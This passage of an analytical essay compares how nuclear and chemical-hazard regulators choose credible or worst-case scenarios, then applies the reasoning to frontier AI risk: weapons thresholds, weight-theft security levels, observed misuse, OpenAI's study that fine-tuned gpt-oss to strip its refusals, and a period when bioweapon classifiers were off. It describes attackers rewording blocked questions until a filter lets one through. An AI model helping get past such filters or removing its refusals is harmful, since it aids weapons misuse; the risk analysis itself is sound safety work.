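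The 2008 calculation assumed, in line with the view of a government research body, that a major tsunami earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench off north-eastern Japan. Historical records showed none off Fukushima itself. TEPCO's managers doubted the assumption, asked a committee of civil engineers to study it further, and built no new defences in the meantime. The company reported the calculated figure to its regulator four days before the tsunami.

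TEPCO had modelled this scenario and estimated the tsunami's height, but the people responsible had put off deciding whether it was credible. Further study was a reasonable response to weak evidence. Leaving the generators exposed in the meantime was harder to justify, because watertight doors or a few generators on higher ground would have cost far less than a sea wall. However, the similarity between the estimated and actual heights seems more significant in hindsight than it is. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court found that the real earthquake was much larger than the one TEPCO had modelled and that the water also came from a different direction, so a wall built to the 2008 calculation would probably not have kept it out.

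### Planning beyond the design basis

Regulators responded by requiring plants to prepare for accidents worse than the ones they were built to withstand. In March 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered American plants to be able to keep the fuel cool and the containment intact after an extreme natural event knocked out their normal and backup power. Owners bought portable pumps, generators and hoses, stored them where a flood or earthquake should not destroy them, and set up two national depots to send more.

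The order is based on what the plant has lost, whatever the cause. A crew that knows the cooling has stopped can often connect a portable pump without knowing whether a wave, a storm or a fire was responsible, so the equipment is useful even against causes nobody listed. But it is less dependable than a barrier already in place, because it relies on people doing hard physical work at a damaged site, possibly in the dark and among debris and radiation.

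European regulators reviewed their plants in 2011 and 2012 through "stress tests". Operators had to consider floods and earthquakes beyond the design basis and find the point at which the plant would lose its essential safety functions. They also had to assume that power supplies and cooling failed one after another, however improbable that was. Engineers use the term "cliff edge" for a point where a slightly stronger hazard does far more damage. At Fukushima, the cliff edge was near the 10-metre ground level. A nine-metre wave would have wrecked the pumps on the shore, and a wave a few metres higher would also reach the generators. Engineers could have found that weakness without resolving the dispute over the 2008 calculation.

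An AI developer could likewise work out how capable an attacker would have to be to defeat its filters, monitoring and account checks together, before anyone agrees on whether such an attacker exists. Somebody must still decide how much margin is enough, which requires judging likelihood, because no plant can withstand every possible wave. But a regulator can check that decision more easily if it knows the plant fails at 10 metres than if the owner reports only that higher waves are not credible.

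## Dropping scenarios below a set frequency

American nuclear regulators never found a fixed test for a credible accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) quotes Clifford Beck's view in 1959 that it was "inherently impossible to give an objective definition" of one. A frequency cut-off replaces judgement about which accidents are credible with a number. The analyst estimates how often each scenario would happen in a year and drops any that fall below the cut-off.

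The estimate for a rare accident usually comes from multiplication, because nobody has seen enough of these accidents to count them. Suppose the gauge on a petrol tank sticks during filling once in ten years, the operator fails to notice one time in 100, and the automatic switch then fails one time in 1,000. The tank would overflow

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.000001 times a year

or once in a million years. If a missing padlock disables the switch, as at Buncefield, the overflow happens once in 1,000 years instead. An analyst who didn't know about the padlock would drop this scenario under a cut-off of one in 100,000 a year, when its true frequency was 100 times the cut-off.

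### Where regulators draw the line

The Netherlands has a very low cut-off. Its national health and environment institute, RIVM, sets out rules for calculating risks around hazardous sites in *Rekenvoorschrift Omgevingsveiligheid Module I* (2020). These rules require companies to report every scenario that has a frequency of at least one in a billion a year and could have effects beyond the site, such as a pressure of 0.1 bar. A company that wants to leave out any other standard scenario must first consult the authorities and give its reasons.

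The figure of one in a billion comes from an older limit on very large accidents. According to RIVM's *Toepassingsgebied, uitgangspunten en beperkingen van het Rekenvoorschrift Omgevingsveiligheid en Safeti-NL* (2026), an earlier decree required planners to compare the chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people against a limit of one in a billion a year. To calculate that chance reliably, analysts had to include every scenario down to that frequency. Even so, two omitted scenarios just below it, each able to kill 1,000 people, would together exceed the limit.

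In the land-use plans that a 2003 law introduced after the Toulouse explosion, French planners sort accidents into five probability classes, from A (more than once in 100 years) to E (at most once in 100,000 years). They can leave a class E accident out of a plan only if the low estimate depends on a passive barrier or on at least two technical safeguards. In the second case, the accident must stay in class E even if the most reliable safeguard always fails. The petrol tank would not qualify, because the switch is its only technical safeguard.

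In the United States, companies that want to build reactors that aren't cooled by ordinary water can sort accidents into frequency bands. The method comes from an industry guide by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI, 2019), and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted it in *Guidance for a Technology-Inclusive, Risk-Informed, and Performance-Based Methodology* (NRC, 2020).

| Band | Frequency per plant per year |
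|---|---|
| Anticipated operational occurrences | 1 in 100 or more |
| Design basis events | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Beyond design basis events | 1 in 2 million to 1 in 10,000 |

An applicant places each event by its average estimate, but has to assess it in both bands if the range of uncertainty crosses a boundary. At the bottom line the applicant uses a pessimistic estimate, which the true frequency has only a 5% chance of exceeding. Suppose the middle estimate for an accident is one in 10 million a year. The accident falls below the line if the pessimistic estimate is three times as high, but stays in if it is ten times as high. The less the applicant knows about an accident's frequency, the harder the accident is to drop. The NRC also tells applicants not to treat the line as a "hard-and-fast cutoff". They should check for cliff edges just beyond it and consider the plant's layers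 of protection.

A new American licensing route, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026 (NRC, 2026). It is optional and leaves the older routes in place (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026). Applicants under Part 53 sort accidents into anticipated, unlikely and very unlikely sequences. The 2020 guide covers only the older routes, though the NRC said in March 2026 that it might extend the guide to Part 53. Such guides are not binding, so the one in 2 million figure is part of an accepted method rather than a legal limit.

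The French cutoff is 10,000 times as high as the Dutch one, but they apply to different events. The Dutch cutoff applies to the escape of the substance, before the analyst considers ignition or wind, while the French classes apply to the fire, explosion or toxic cloud that follows. If a substance escapes once in 100,000 years and ignites one time in ten, the fire happens once in a million years.

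### Planning land by consequence or by risk

European countries differ in how much weight they give to accident frequency when deciding what people may build near a chemical site. Some plan by consequence, choosing a reference accident and keeping homes beyond its reach. Others plan by risk, combining the harm from each accident with its likelihood. The main Dutch limit is a one-in-a-million chance per year that an accident at the site would kill an unprotected person who stayed outdoors in the same spot the whole time.

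Planners using different methods could reach opposite decisions about the house 1,000 feet from the propane depot. The Purple Book, a set of Dutch guidelines from 1999, gives a one in 2 million chance per year that a pressurised tank bursts and loses everything at once. It gives the same figure for a tank that empties over ten minutes. Counting only these two accidents, the risk of death for a person at the house is less than one in a million a year, since not every such accident would kill someone at that distance. A Dutch planner could therefore allow the house. A planner who used the loss of the tank as the reference accident, as EPA does for its circle, would not allow it.

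Planning by consequence avoids arguments about frequencies, but someone still has to judge likelihood when choosing the reference accident. German guidance for sites whose details planners don't yet know assumes a leak from a hole as wide as a 25-millimetre pipe and leaves out the sudden rupture of a tank. That choice makes sense only if a rupture is unlikely enough to ignore. Britain's HSE calculates risk around many sites with toxic substances, but it based its advice at Buncefield on a single scenario, a pool fire.

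Risk-based planning depends on risk estimates, and companies have an interest in low ones. The Dutch government dealt with this by prescribing both the failure frequencies and the software, after a 2001 comparison found that consultants still reached different results from the same guidelines. According to RIVM, companies now have no legal way to substitute their own frequencies. This stops them from arguing that a scenario falls below the cutoff, but it also means that a neglected tank gets the same failure frequency as a well-maintained one.

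Since 2024 Dutch planners have also had to consider "attention areas", which show how far a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could reach. The software ignores effects in these areas only if their frequency is below 10⁻²⁰ a year. RIVM calls this number arbitrary and says it is meant to ensure that every scenario in the calculation counts. The Netherlands thus uses likelihood to set its limit on individual risk and consequences to show where people may need protection.

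### Choosing releases by more than frequency

*Reference criteria for the identification of accident scenarios* (Tugnoli, Gyenes and colleagues, 2013) proposed four tests for choosing the accidents that land-use planners in Europe should consider.

| Test | Consider | May leave out, depending on national rules |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | One in a million a year or more, or repeated in accident records | Rarer |
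| Severity | Fireball, flash fire, vapour cloud explosion, toxic cloud | Pool fire, jet fire, confined explosion |
| Speed | Too fast for an effective response | Slow enough for some protection |
| Safeguards | None, or ones that need people or working equipment | Passive barriers |

The analyst gives each scenario the strictest rating it receives on the first three tests, then looks at the safeguards. A large vapour cloud explosion therefore stays on the list however rare it seems. The Buncefield explosion would also have stayed because accident records already contained several explosions after tanks overflowed. Only an inherent safeguard, such as a vessel strong enough to withstand a vacuum, is by itself a reasonable ground for leaving out an accident.

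The tests are cautious, but they may not save much work. When Tugnoli and colleagues applied them to a typical tank of flammable liquid, every scenario on the list had at least one outcome that planners should consider. An analyst could shorten the list only after learning the actual liquid, equipment and site. Tugnoli and colleagues report that some countries instead neglect rare scenarios, and that the cutoff in Italian practice is between one in 100 million and one in a million a year.

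They based their own figure of one in a million on limits on individual risk. That figure is cautious for a single scenario, because a person near the site would survive some of the accidents, but it is much less cautious for a site with hundreds of scenarios.

### How dropped scenarios add up

Suppose a plant has 500 scenarios, each with a frequency just under one in a million a year. A cut-off at one in a million removes them all. The chance that at least one of them happens is nearly

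500 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/2,000 a year

Over 40 years of operation, that is about 2%. A report that listed only the remaining scenarios would show none of this risk.

Whether a scenario is dropped also depends on how finely the analyst divides the scenarios. A pipe break with a frequency of one in 100,000 a year is well above a line of one in a million. If the analyst splits it into twelve equally likely scenarios, one for each wind direction, each has a frequency of one in 1.2 million and falls below the line, though the pipe is just as likely to break. This can happen without any intention to hide a risk, because more detailed models have more branches. The two ways of losing the depot's propane tank are a real example. Each has a frequency of one in 2 million a year, which is below the line, but together they reach it.

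Companies can also make a scenario look rare by counting only the hours in which it could happen. A dangerous task done for one hour a week has less than 1% of the yearly accident frequency it would have if done continuously. HSE's *Risk analyses or 'predictive' aspects of comah safety reports*, its guidance for explosives sites, calls it poor practice to rely solely on short exposure times to reduce risk, especially where the short time isn't inherent to the task.

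### Grouping, caps and sliding cut-offs

One remedy is to group similar scenarios before comparing them with the cut-off. The NRC accepts "event families", sets of accidents that begin in similar ways, challenge the same safety functions and release similar material. Dutch rules use three scenarios for an ordinary storage tank: it bursts, it empties in ten minutes, or it leaks through a 10-millimetre hole. These stand for everything else that might happen to the tank, including an overflow through its vents. RIVM groups scenarios this way to limit the work and because there isn't enough failure data to support finer distinctions.

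Grouping scenarios prevents analysts from splitting one into parts that each fall below the cutoff, but the scenario chosen to represent the group may be a poor model of the others. For a railway tank car, the Dutch calculation assumes a horizontal jet through a round hole one metre above the ground. RIVM acknowledges that a real accident might tear the bottom of the tank and send the liquid straight down, which would form a different pool and cloud.

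Another remedy is a cap on the total frequency of everything the analyst drops:

Σ fᵢ ≤ F, summed over the dropped scenarios

Here fᵢ is the frequency of a dropped scenario and F is the cap. With a cap of one in a million a year, the plant with 500 rare scenarios could drop only one of them. Splitting a scenario no longer helps, because the pieces add up to the same total. The American guide limits some totals. For example, it limits the average risk of early death within a mile of the plant's boundary to one in 2 million a year. But that total covers the events the applicant has kept, so it doesn't replace a cap on the dropped ones, and no cap can include scenarios that nobody listed.

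A cut-off can also fall as severity rises. The old Dutch guideline for accidents that kill many people followed the formula

F(N) = 0.001 / N²

where F(N) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. It gives one in 100,000 for ten deaths, one in 10 million for 100, and one in a billion for 1,000. Ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times as rare. The American target for reactors also tightens faster than the harm grows. It runs from a dose of 25 rem at one in 10,000 a year to 750 rem at one in 2 million, so the dose rises 30-fold while the frequency falls 200-fold. The NRC stresses that this is a tool for judging which events matter and not a limit that a plant must meet.

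A sliding cut-off keeps assessors from dropping rare disasters too easily, but it becomes unusable for the largest ones. For an accident that could kill a million people, the Dutch formula sets the cut-off at one in a million billion a year. No analyst can show that an accident is that rare, so in practice the assessor would have to keep every such scenario that was physically possible, which amounts to worst-case analysis.

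### Making operators state their reasons

Inspectors in Ireland and Britain focus on how an operator justifies what it leaves out. Under the Health and Safety Authority's *Guidance to Inspectors on the Assessment of Safety Reports* (2017), Irish inspectors look for clear criteria for excluding accidents from a safety report. If a report doesn't describe the consequences of some major accidents, it has to state why. As in Britain, operators can leave out a meteor strike but not the sudden failure of a vessel. They can usually leave out terrorism and the simultaneous failure of several systems of proven reliability. The authority may reject an entire report if it has no representative worst cases.

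The Health and Safety Authority also recognises that small accidents can add up. An operator may leave out toxic gas leaks through holes of less than 10 millimetres if it shows that they would not cause a major accident. But if a long stretch of vulnerable pipework runs through a small area, the risk to workers nearby may be significant, and the operator should include the leaks.

In Britain, HSE wants explosives sites to describe their key assumptions, especially any that remove significant events from the representative set. A separate HSE policy, *COMAH Safety Reports*, covers how far an accident would reach and whom it would harm. Operators had been reluctant to give casualty numbers because safety reports go on a public register. HSE insists on information about severity but accepts bands, such as 20 to 100 people at risk of death. It warns that operators tend to choose the lower band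 when an estimate spans two. Operators must include low-frequency, high-consequence accidents however they present the information.

An accident's low frequency can justify spending less on preventing it, but it doesn't justify leaving the accident out of the report. HSE's reasons are that an operator needs to know how many people the accident could kill before it can judge whether its safeguards are sufficient, and that local authorities need the same information for their emergency plans.

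### Britain's reasonable worst case

The British government uses a looser cut-off for national emergencies. Its National Risk Register describes most risks using a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event after officials have set aside highly unlikely variations. The register then rates each scenario's likelihood and impact on five-point scales. The lowest likelihood rating covers any probability below 0.2% (over five years, for accidents and natural hazards), so a one-in-a-thousand event gets the same likelihood rating as a one-in-a-million event.

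A single scenario gives hospitals, councils and police forces the same assumptions to plan with, but it can also lead them all to prepare for the wrong emergency. The 2017 register described an influenza pandemic that could kill up to 750,000 people in Britain, but put deaths from a new infectious disease at about 100 at most. Covid-19, a new infectious disease, killed more than 200,000 people there.

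The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in July 2024 that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It recommended relying less on single reasonable worst-case scenarios and using a wider range. The influenza scenario was already severe enough, so a lower cut-off for influenza would not have helped. The problem was that planners expected the disease to spread whatever they did, and they prepared more to cope with deaths than to prevent them. A scenario in which testing and isolation could slow the disease would have required different preparations. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the government's method, had also recommended using several scenarios for each risk to explore the uncertainty.

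### When the estimate may be wrong

A cut-off is reliable only if the frequency estimates compared with it are reliable. Pasman and Rogers report in *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?* that independent analysts can reach results that differ by orders of magnitude. They consider it virtually impossible to check estimates for rare catastrophes by experiment. With a cut-off of one in a million a year, an analyst who estimates an accident's frequency at one in 100,000 a year would keep the scenario, while another who estimates it at one in 10 million a year would drop it.

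The method behind an estimate can also be mistaken, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg argued in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Let A mean that the argument behind the estimate is sound, and X that the accident happens. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an analyst estimates the yearly chance of an accident at one in 10 billion, well below the Dutch line. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument contains a serious error, and in that case the accident's chance is one in 10,000. The second term is then

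1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

This total is 1,000 times the analyst's estimate and 100 times the Dutch cut-off. Refining the original calculation would hardly change it, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. An independent check of the argument would change it more. The French test helps for the same reason, because it involves checking whether an accident would still be rare if the best safeguard didn't work.

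New technology makes such errors more likely. In 2019, the NRC's independent safety advisers warned of "a tendency to believe in the perfection of new designs", particularly designs meant to eliminate the main failures of older ones. The advisers wanted designers to search for new accidents from scratch. The NRC adopted this advice in its 2026 guide because people who start from an old list tend to check which entries apply and overlook accidents that aren't on it.

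Developers have very little experience with frontier AI from which to estimate a frequency. Suppose a developer has run ten comparable models for two years each without a catastrophe. By the same calculation that gave one in 500 for 1,500 reactor-years, those 20 model-years show with 95% confidence only that the yearly chance of a catastrophe per model is below about 14%. Even that bound assumes that the next model will behave like the earlier ones and that people will use it in the same way.

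Deliberate misuse is even harder to assign a frequency to. RIVM leaves sabotage and terrorism out of its calculations partly because their likelihood is hard to estimate and can change from year to year with world events. That may be reasonable for deciding where to build houses, since a government can deal with terrorism separately. An AI developer that did the same would remove many of the scenarios its safeguards exist to prevent. To drop a misuse scenario, the developer would need a reason other than rarity, such as evidence that the model can't help with a step the attacker couldn't manage alone. Evaluators can test the model for this, but nobody can yet check that an attack would happen less than once in a million years.

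## Choosing the attacker and what the attacker can get from the model

Past frequencies predict equipment failures better than attacks, because attackers change their plans when defences change. A depot's petrol gauge will stick about as often after the owner improves the alarms as it did before. But if the owner posts a guard at the front gate, a burglar will try the back fence, so last year's count of break-ins at the front will be a poor guide to next year's break-ins.

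Attackers can adapt to an AI model's filters. Suppose a filter blocks 99 of every 100 dangerous questions. If people asked such questions only by accident, about one in 100 would get an answer. But an attacker can keep rewording a blocked question. If each attempt had an independent one-in-100 chance of getting through, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success, and the attacker could then reuse the wording that worked.

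People who assess the risk of deliberate harm usually start by describing the attacker, including how many people are involved and what skills, money and inside help they have. American nuclear regulators have written such descriptions since the 1970s.

### The design basis threat

The owner of a nuclear plant has to defend it against a "design basis threat", which the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* describes as the most severe attack that the plant's guards must be able to repel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations have included a design basis threat since 1979.

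The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) strengthened the requirement after the attacks of 11 September 2001, first by order in 2003 and then in its rule *Design Basis Threat* (2007). Plant owners must assume that attackers are willing to kill and die, may arrive in several coordinated groups and may have help from an employee. The attackers may come by land or water, bring a vehicle bomb or attack the plant's computers. The NRC leaves the number of attackers, their exact weapons and the size of the bomb out of the public rule. It keeps those details in restricted documents, which it can revise after a threat review without rewriting the rule.

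The NRC decided how strong the attackers should be by considering the threats "against which private security forces should reasonably have to defend". Unlike the test for a credible accident, this one depends on what guards can do as well as on what might happen. An attack by a foreign army could become quite likely in wartime and would still be outside the design basis threat, because a power company can't reasonably be expected to fight an army. Under a separate rule from 1967, owners need not design their plants to withstand attacks by an enemy of the United States, which the government is responsible for stopping.

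Several commenters on the 2007 rule wanted nuclear plants to prepare for a force comparable to the 19 hijackers of 2001. The NRC disagreed, citing an official US report that described four separate but coordinated hijackings, which would make each attack the work of four or five people. It acknowledged that the FBI had counted the same events as one act by four teams. Splitting an attack into parts can make the attacker look smaller, much as splitting an accident into parts can push it below a frequency cut-off. The NRC chose the size of the force using a statistical analysis, but outsiders can't check the result because the number is secret.

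In 2004 a citizens' group, the Committee to Bridge the Gap, petitioned the NRC to require shields that could protect reactors from a jumbo jet. The NRC left air attack out of its 2007 rule because it thought stronger airport and airline security was the best protection. That is a reasonable argument against relying on guards, who can't stop an airliner, and keeping hijackers off planes protects every possible target. It is a weaker answer to the petition, which asked for shields that don't depend on guards.

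In 2009 the NRC began requiring designers of new reactors to assess the effects of a large airliner crash. It has since proposed to let that requirement expire on 8 January 2027, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO*.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also proposed to rewrite its wider security rules in June 2026, after President Trump ordered it to make them less burdensome and "responsive to credible risks". Its *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) estimates that the changes would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects that owners could dramatically weaken their defences. Attack records can't settle the argument, because decades without an attack may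 mean either that the guards deterred attackers or that there were no attackers to deter.

### The attackers in Anthropic's weapons thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In the threshold for known weapons, the attackers are individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. A model reaches it if the model could significantly help them obtain and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

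For novel weapons, which could do at least as much harm as Covid-19, the attacker is a well-resourced team. In Anthropic's example, the team has millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from leading universities. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace a world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise need to recruit. There may be only a few hundred such specialists.

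Anthropic explains in a footnote that it means teams "realistic for real-world threat actors". The threshold for novel weapons therefore combines an extreme harm with a credible attacker. Assuming a stronger attacker wouldn't necessarily make the assessment more cautious. A state weapons programme may already employ the specialists, so the model would add little to the programme's abilities. A person with no training might fail even with the model's help. The marginal risk is likely to be greatest for attackers in between.

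According to the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic applies similar reasoning to known weapons. The company expects AI to make little difference to well-resourced groups, because they could already make such weapons. thezvi objects that making a task much easier still matters, even for people who could already do it.

The amount of help matters as much as the choice of attacker. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" such attackers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). It now covers only those that could "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, a model it offered only to invited organisations, was below this threshold but could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" without safeguards.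 The old wording would have made it harder to argue that the model was below the threshold. The new wording is more specific, but thezvi worries that it leaves out other ways a model could help.

There is little evidence about how often anyone would attempt an attack. Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February 2026, noted that terrorists had used chemical and biological weapons only rarely and with limited casualties. It also cited preliminary analysis suggesting that AI could make such attacks materially more likely.

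For novel weapons, thezvi reports three estimates from Anthropic's second Risk Report, published in August. There is a 1% to 10% chance that a given group tries to develop such a weapon, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that a finished weapon gets used, deliberately or by accident. Multiplying the lowest figures gives

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 1/200,000 per group per decade

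and multiplying the highest gives 1/500. With ten such groups, the range is roughly one in 20,000 to one in 50 per decade, which matches the totals that thezvi quotes.

thezvi thinks some of these estimates are far too low, especially the chance that a large state makes an attempt and the chance of an accidental release. The probabilities may also rise together as models improve. If AI doubles the chance of success, more groups may decide that an attempt is worth making. If the chance of an attempt doubles as well, the risk is four times as high, whereas an analyst who updated only the success rate would expect it to double.

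### RAND's security levels

An attacker who steals a model's weights can run the model without the company's filters. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes five levels of protection against such theft. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker that the defences could probably stop, with a rough limit on what that attacker would spend on one operation.

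| Security level | Attackers the defences should stop | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion |

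Like the design basis threat, these levels describe the attacker and leave the defender to work out which security measures are sufficient. The attacker's budget grows tenfold from level 1 to 2 and from level 3 to 4, and a hundredfold from level 2 to 3 and from level 4 to 5.

Anthropic recommends roughly level 4 for any developer whose models reach the novel-weapons threshold. It doesn't promise to meet that standard alone, because it thinks careless competitors would then set the pace of AI development. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's account of the second Risk Report, the company's current defences should stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. They don't cover sophisticated insiders or states with new methods of attack, and Anthropic states that no frontier developer can currently stop these attackers.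 This level of protection is closest to level 3, although RAND included insiders at that level.

The NRC could leave hijackers to airports and airlines, which already had security staff to stop them. An AI company that leaves foreign intelligence services out of its risk assessment has no obvious equivalent to rely on. Admitting the gap doesn't make the weights any safer, but it lets governments decide whether to help.

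The wording of the capability threshold also affects how much security Anthropic recommends. A thief would have Mythos 5 without its safeguards, and Anthropic thinks that version could significantly help a well-resourced team. But Anthropic places the model below the novel-weapons threshold, so the level 4 security it recommends for that threshold doesn't apply.

### What observed misuse can show

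Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware sellers and political activists. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Suspected members of an extortion gang went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The radio station WDBO (2026) reports that someone asked Claude, Anthropic's model, for help making a virus more harmful.

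Anthropic concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". In the cases it describes, individuals and small groups ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. If that is right, assessors need to consider what each attacker could do with the tools already available, not only the skills they have without AI. A criminal with a good model may be able to do what only a state agency could do before. Anthropic chose its most notable cases and estimated for itself how much the AI had helped, so the cases are better evidence that such attackers exist than of how common they are.

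Observed misuse gives only a lower bound on what attackers would try. Anthropic can count the attackers it detects on its own service, but it can't see what people do with published weights on their own computers. The misuse it detected was also mainly of its weaker models. The only misuse it found of its stronger Fable and Mythos models was one attempt to copy a model's abilities. The safeguards on those models may have stopped attackers, or Anthropic may have missed some. Someone waiting for a more capable model won't appear in the records.

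Sighting an attacker is therefore a good reason to add it to the list, but attackers shouldn't be removed just because nobody has sighted them. Groups with suspected state sponsors already use Anthropic's models against other targets, so it would be hard to argue that state-sponsored theft of the weights isn't credible. Sightings give a lower bound on the number of attempts, but not on the harm that AI added, because some of these attackers would probably have succeeded without Claude.

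### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

After choosing an attacker, the assessor has to decide how much of the model's ability that attacker could use. OpenAI faced this question before it published the weights of its model gpt-oss in August 2025. Testing the model as released would have been misleading, because it refused to answer many dangerous questions and an attacker with the weights could remove those refusals.

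Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, asked how dangerous gpt-oss could become if an attacker altered it to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They assumed a technically skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing and train the model further, but couldn't build an equally good model from scratch. They called this attacker realistic, which makes it a credible case despite the study's title. Their effort to bring out the model's abilities was closer to a worst case, because they used OpenAI's most effective in-house methods.

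They compared the altered model with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

| Compared with | Altered gpt-oss in biology | Altered gpt-oss in cybersecurity |
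|---|---|---|
| o3 | Slightly better on one in-house test and worse on the others; similar on average in outside tests | No better on any test |
| Open-weight models | Generally the most capable, often by a small margin | Not compared |
| Human experts | Better on some written questions, worse at finding errors in laboratory procedures | No measured comparison |

On one set of biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version did better than the expert baseline. Testing only the released model would not have shown this ability. The additional training made little difference in cybersecurity. None of the models could complete the simulated network attacks without hints.

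Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological risk but didn't substantially advance what open models could do. OpenAI considered these results when deciding to release the model. The study didn't cover self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI tracks, because the researchers thought gpt-oss was far from dangerous in that area.

The researchers didn't alter the rival open models as they had altered gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do and overestimated the risk that gpt-oss added. But their training data were limited and their tools fairly simple, so a determined attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than they did.

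They also warned against relying only on marginal risk. Suppose five developers in turn each publish a model that scores three points higher than the best one already available. Each increase is small, but together they raise the best available score by 15 points. A developer therefore also needs a limit on absolute risk, the total danger from the model regardless of what else is available.

### METR's review

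OpenAI asked METR and other outside reviewers to comment on the study's methods before the release. METR could recommend additional tests or better ways to bring out dangerous abilities, but only ones OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. METR didn't assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. It asked OpenAI to check a test of errors in biology procedures, train the model on material closer to that test, and report how performance changed with more computing power. It also asked OpenAI to state its assumptions about the attacker, distinguish refusals from a lack of ability, and explain what would count as High capability.

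The test of biology procedures mattered because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 hadn't already done better than the expert baseline. This put o3 close to the High threshold, so the comparison with it was less reassuring than "below High" suggests. An earlier version of the procedures test had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and ran all the models again.

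OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted. METR counted eight as fully carried out, including five of the six urgent ones, and considered the other urgent one, clear criteria for High capability, only partly addressed. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biological and chemical risk, but it didn't share them or the reasons for them, so outsiders couldn't check how much more capable gpt-oss would have had to be to fail.

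METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve METR's account of the work. OpenAI asked METR to remove a passage comparing an early draft of the study with the published version, and METR did so. METR states that its conclusions didn't change. METR's review still improved the tests, but METR was checking OpenAI's methods within limits that OpenAI had set.

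METR also pointed out an attacker that the study didn't cover. A biology company might retrain the model extensively for legitimate work and publish the new version, which others could then develop further. An attacker at the end of that chain wouldn't need millions of dollars or much expertise.

### Matching the attacker or assuming the most

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation techniques and try not to underestimate the model or let it deceive them. Their evaluators must get at least as much from the model as the attackers in a scenario realistically could, and test it with at least the tools it will have in normal use. The code allows for some attackers being unable to bring out a model's full ability.

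This requirement to match the attacker is a credible-case standard, and how strict it is depends on which attackers the developer's scenarios include. If the only attacker is a novice typing questions into a chat window, evaluators have less to match than OpenAI did for gpt-oss. If the attacker is a state that has stolen the weights, evaluators may have more to match, because a state could spend far more than the attacker OpenAI assumed.

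Published weights justify a stricter standard because the developer can't respond to later discoveries. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that somebody finds a way to bring out a dangerous ability that the evaluators missed. The chance that this happens within five years is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

A company that runs a monitored service may notice a new attack method and block it. A developer that publishes the weights has to consider the most capable attacker who will ever have them, including one who uses methods not yet invented. Even the gpt-oss study could test only methods available in 2025, so its results may understate what attackers can do with the model later.

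For a monitored service, it is more reasonable to test against credible attackers than worst-case ones, and to repeat the tests as attackers improve. This works only if the company can recognise misuse. rud.is reports that Anthropic plans to keep records for 30 days on its most capable models, because a harmful project may consist of requests that look innocent one at a time. Theft still requires a worst-case estimate of what a thief could do with the weights, because a company can't recall them once they are stolen. The company should estimate the likelihood of theft separately.

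### When the filters are off

An assessor who expects an attacker to get less than the model's full ability is often assuming that the company's safeguards work. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its most important safeguards had been missing from part of its system for eleven months.

Anthropic uses separate AI programs, called classifiers, to block conversations that could help someone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers didn't run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable attackers described in Anthropic's weapons thresholds.

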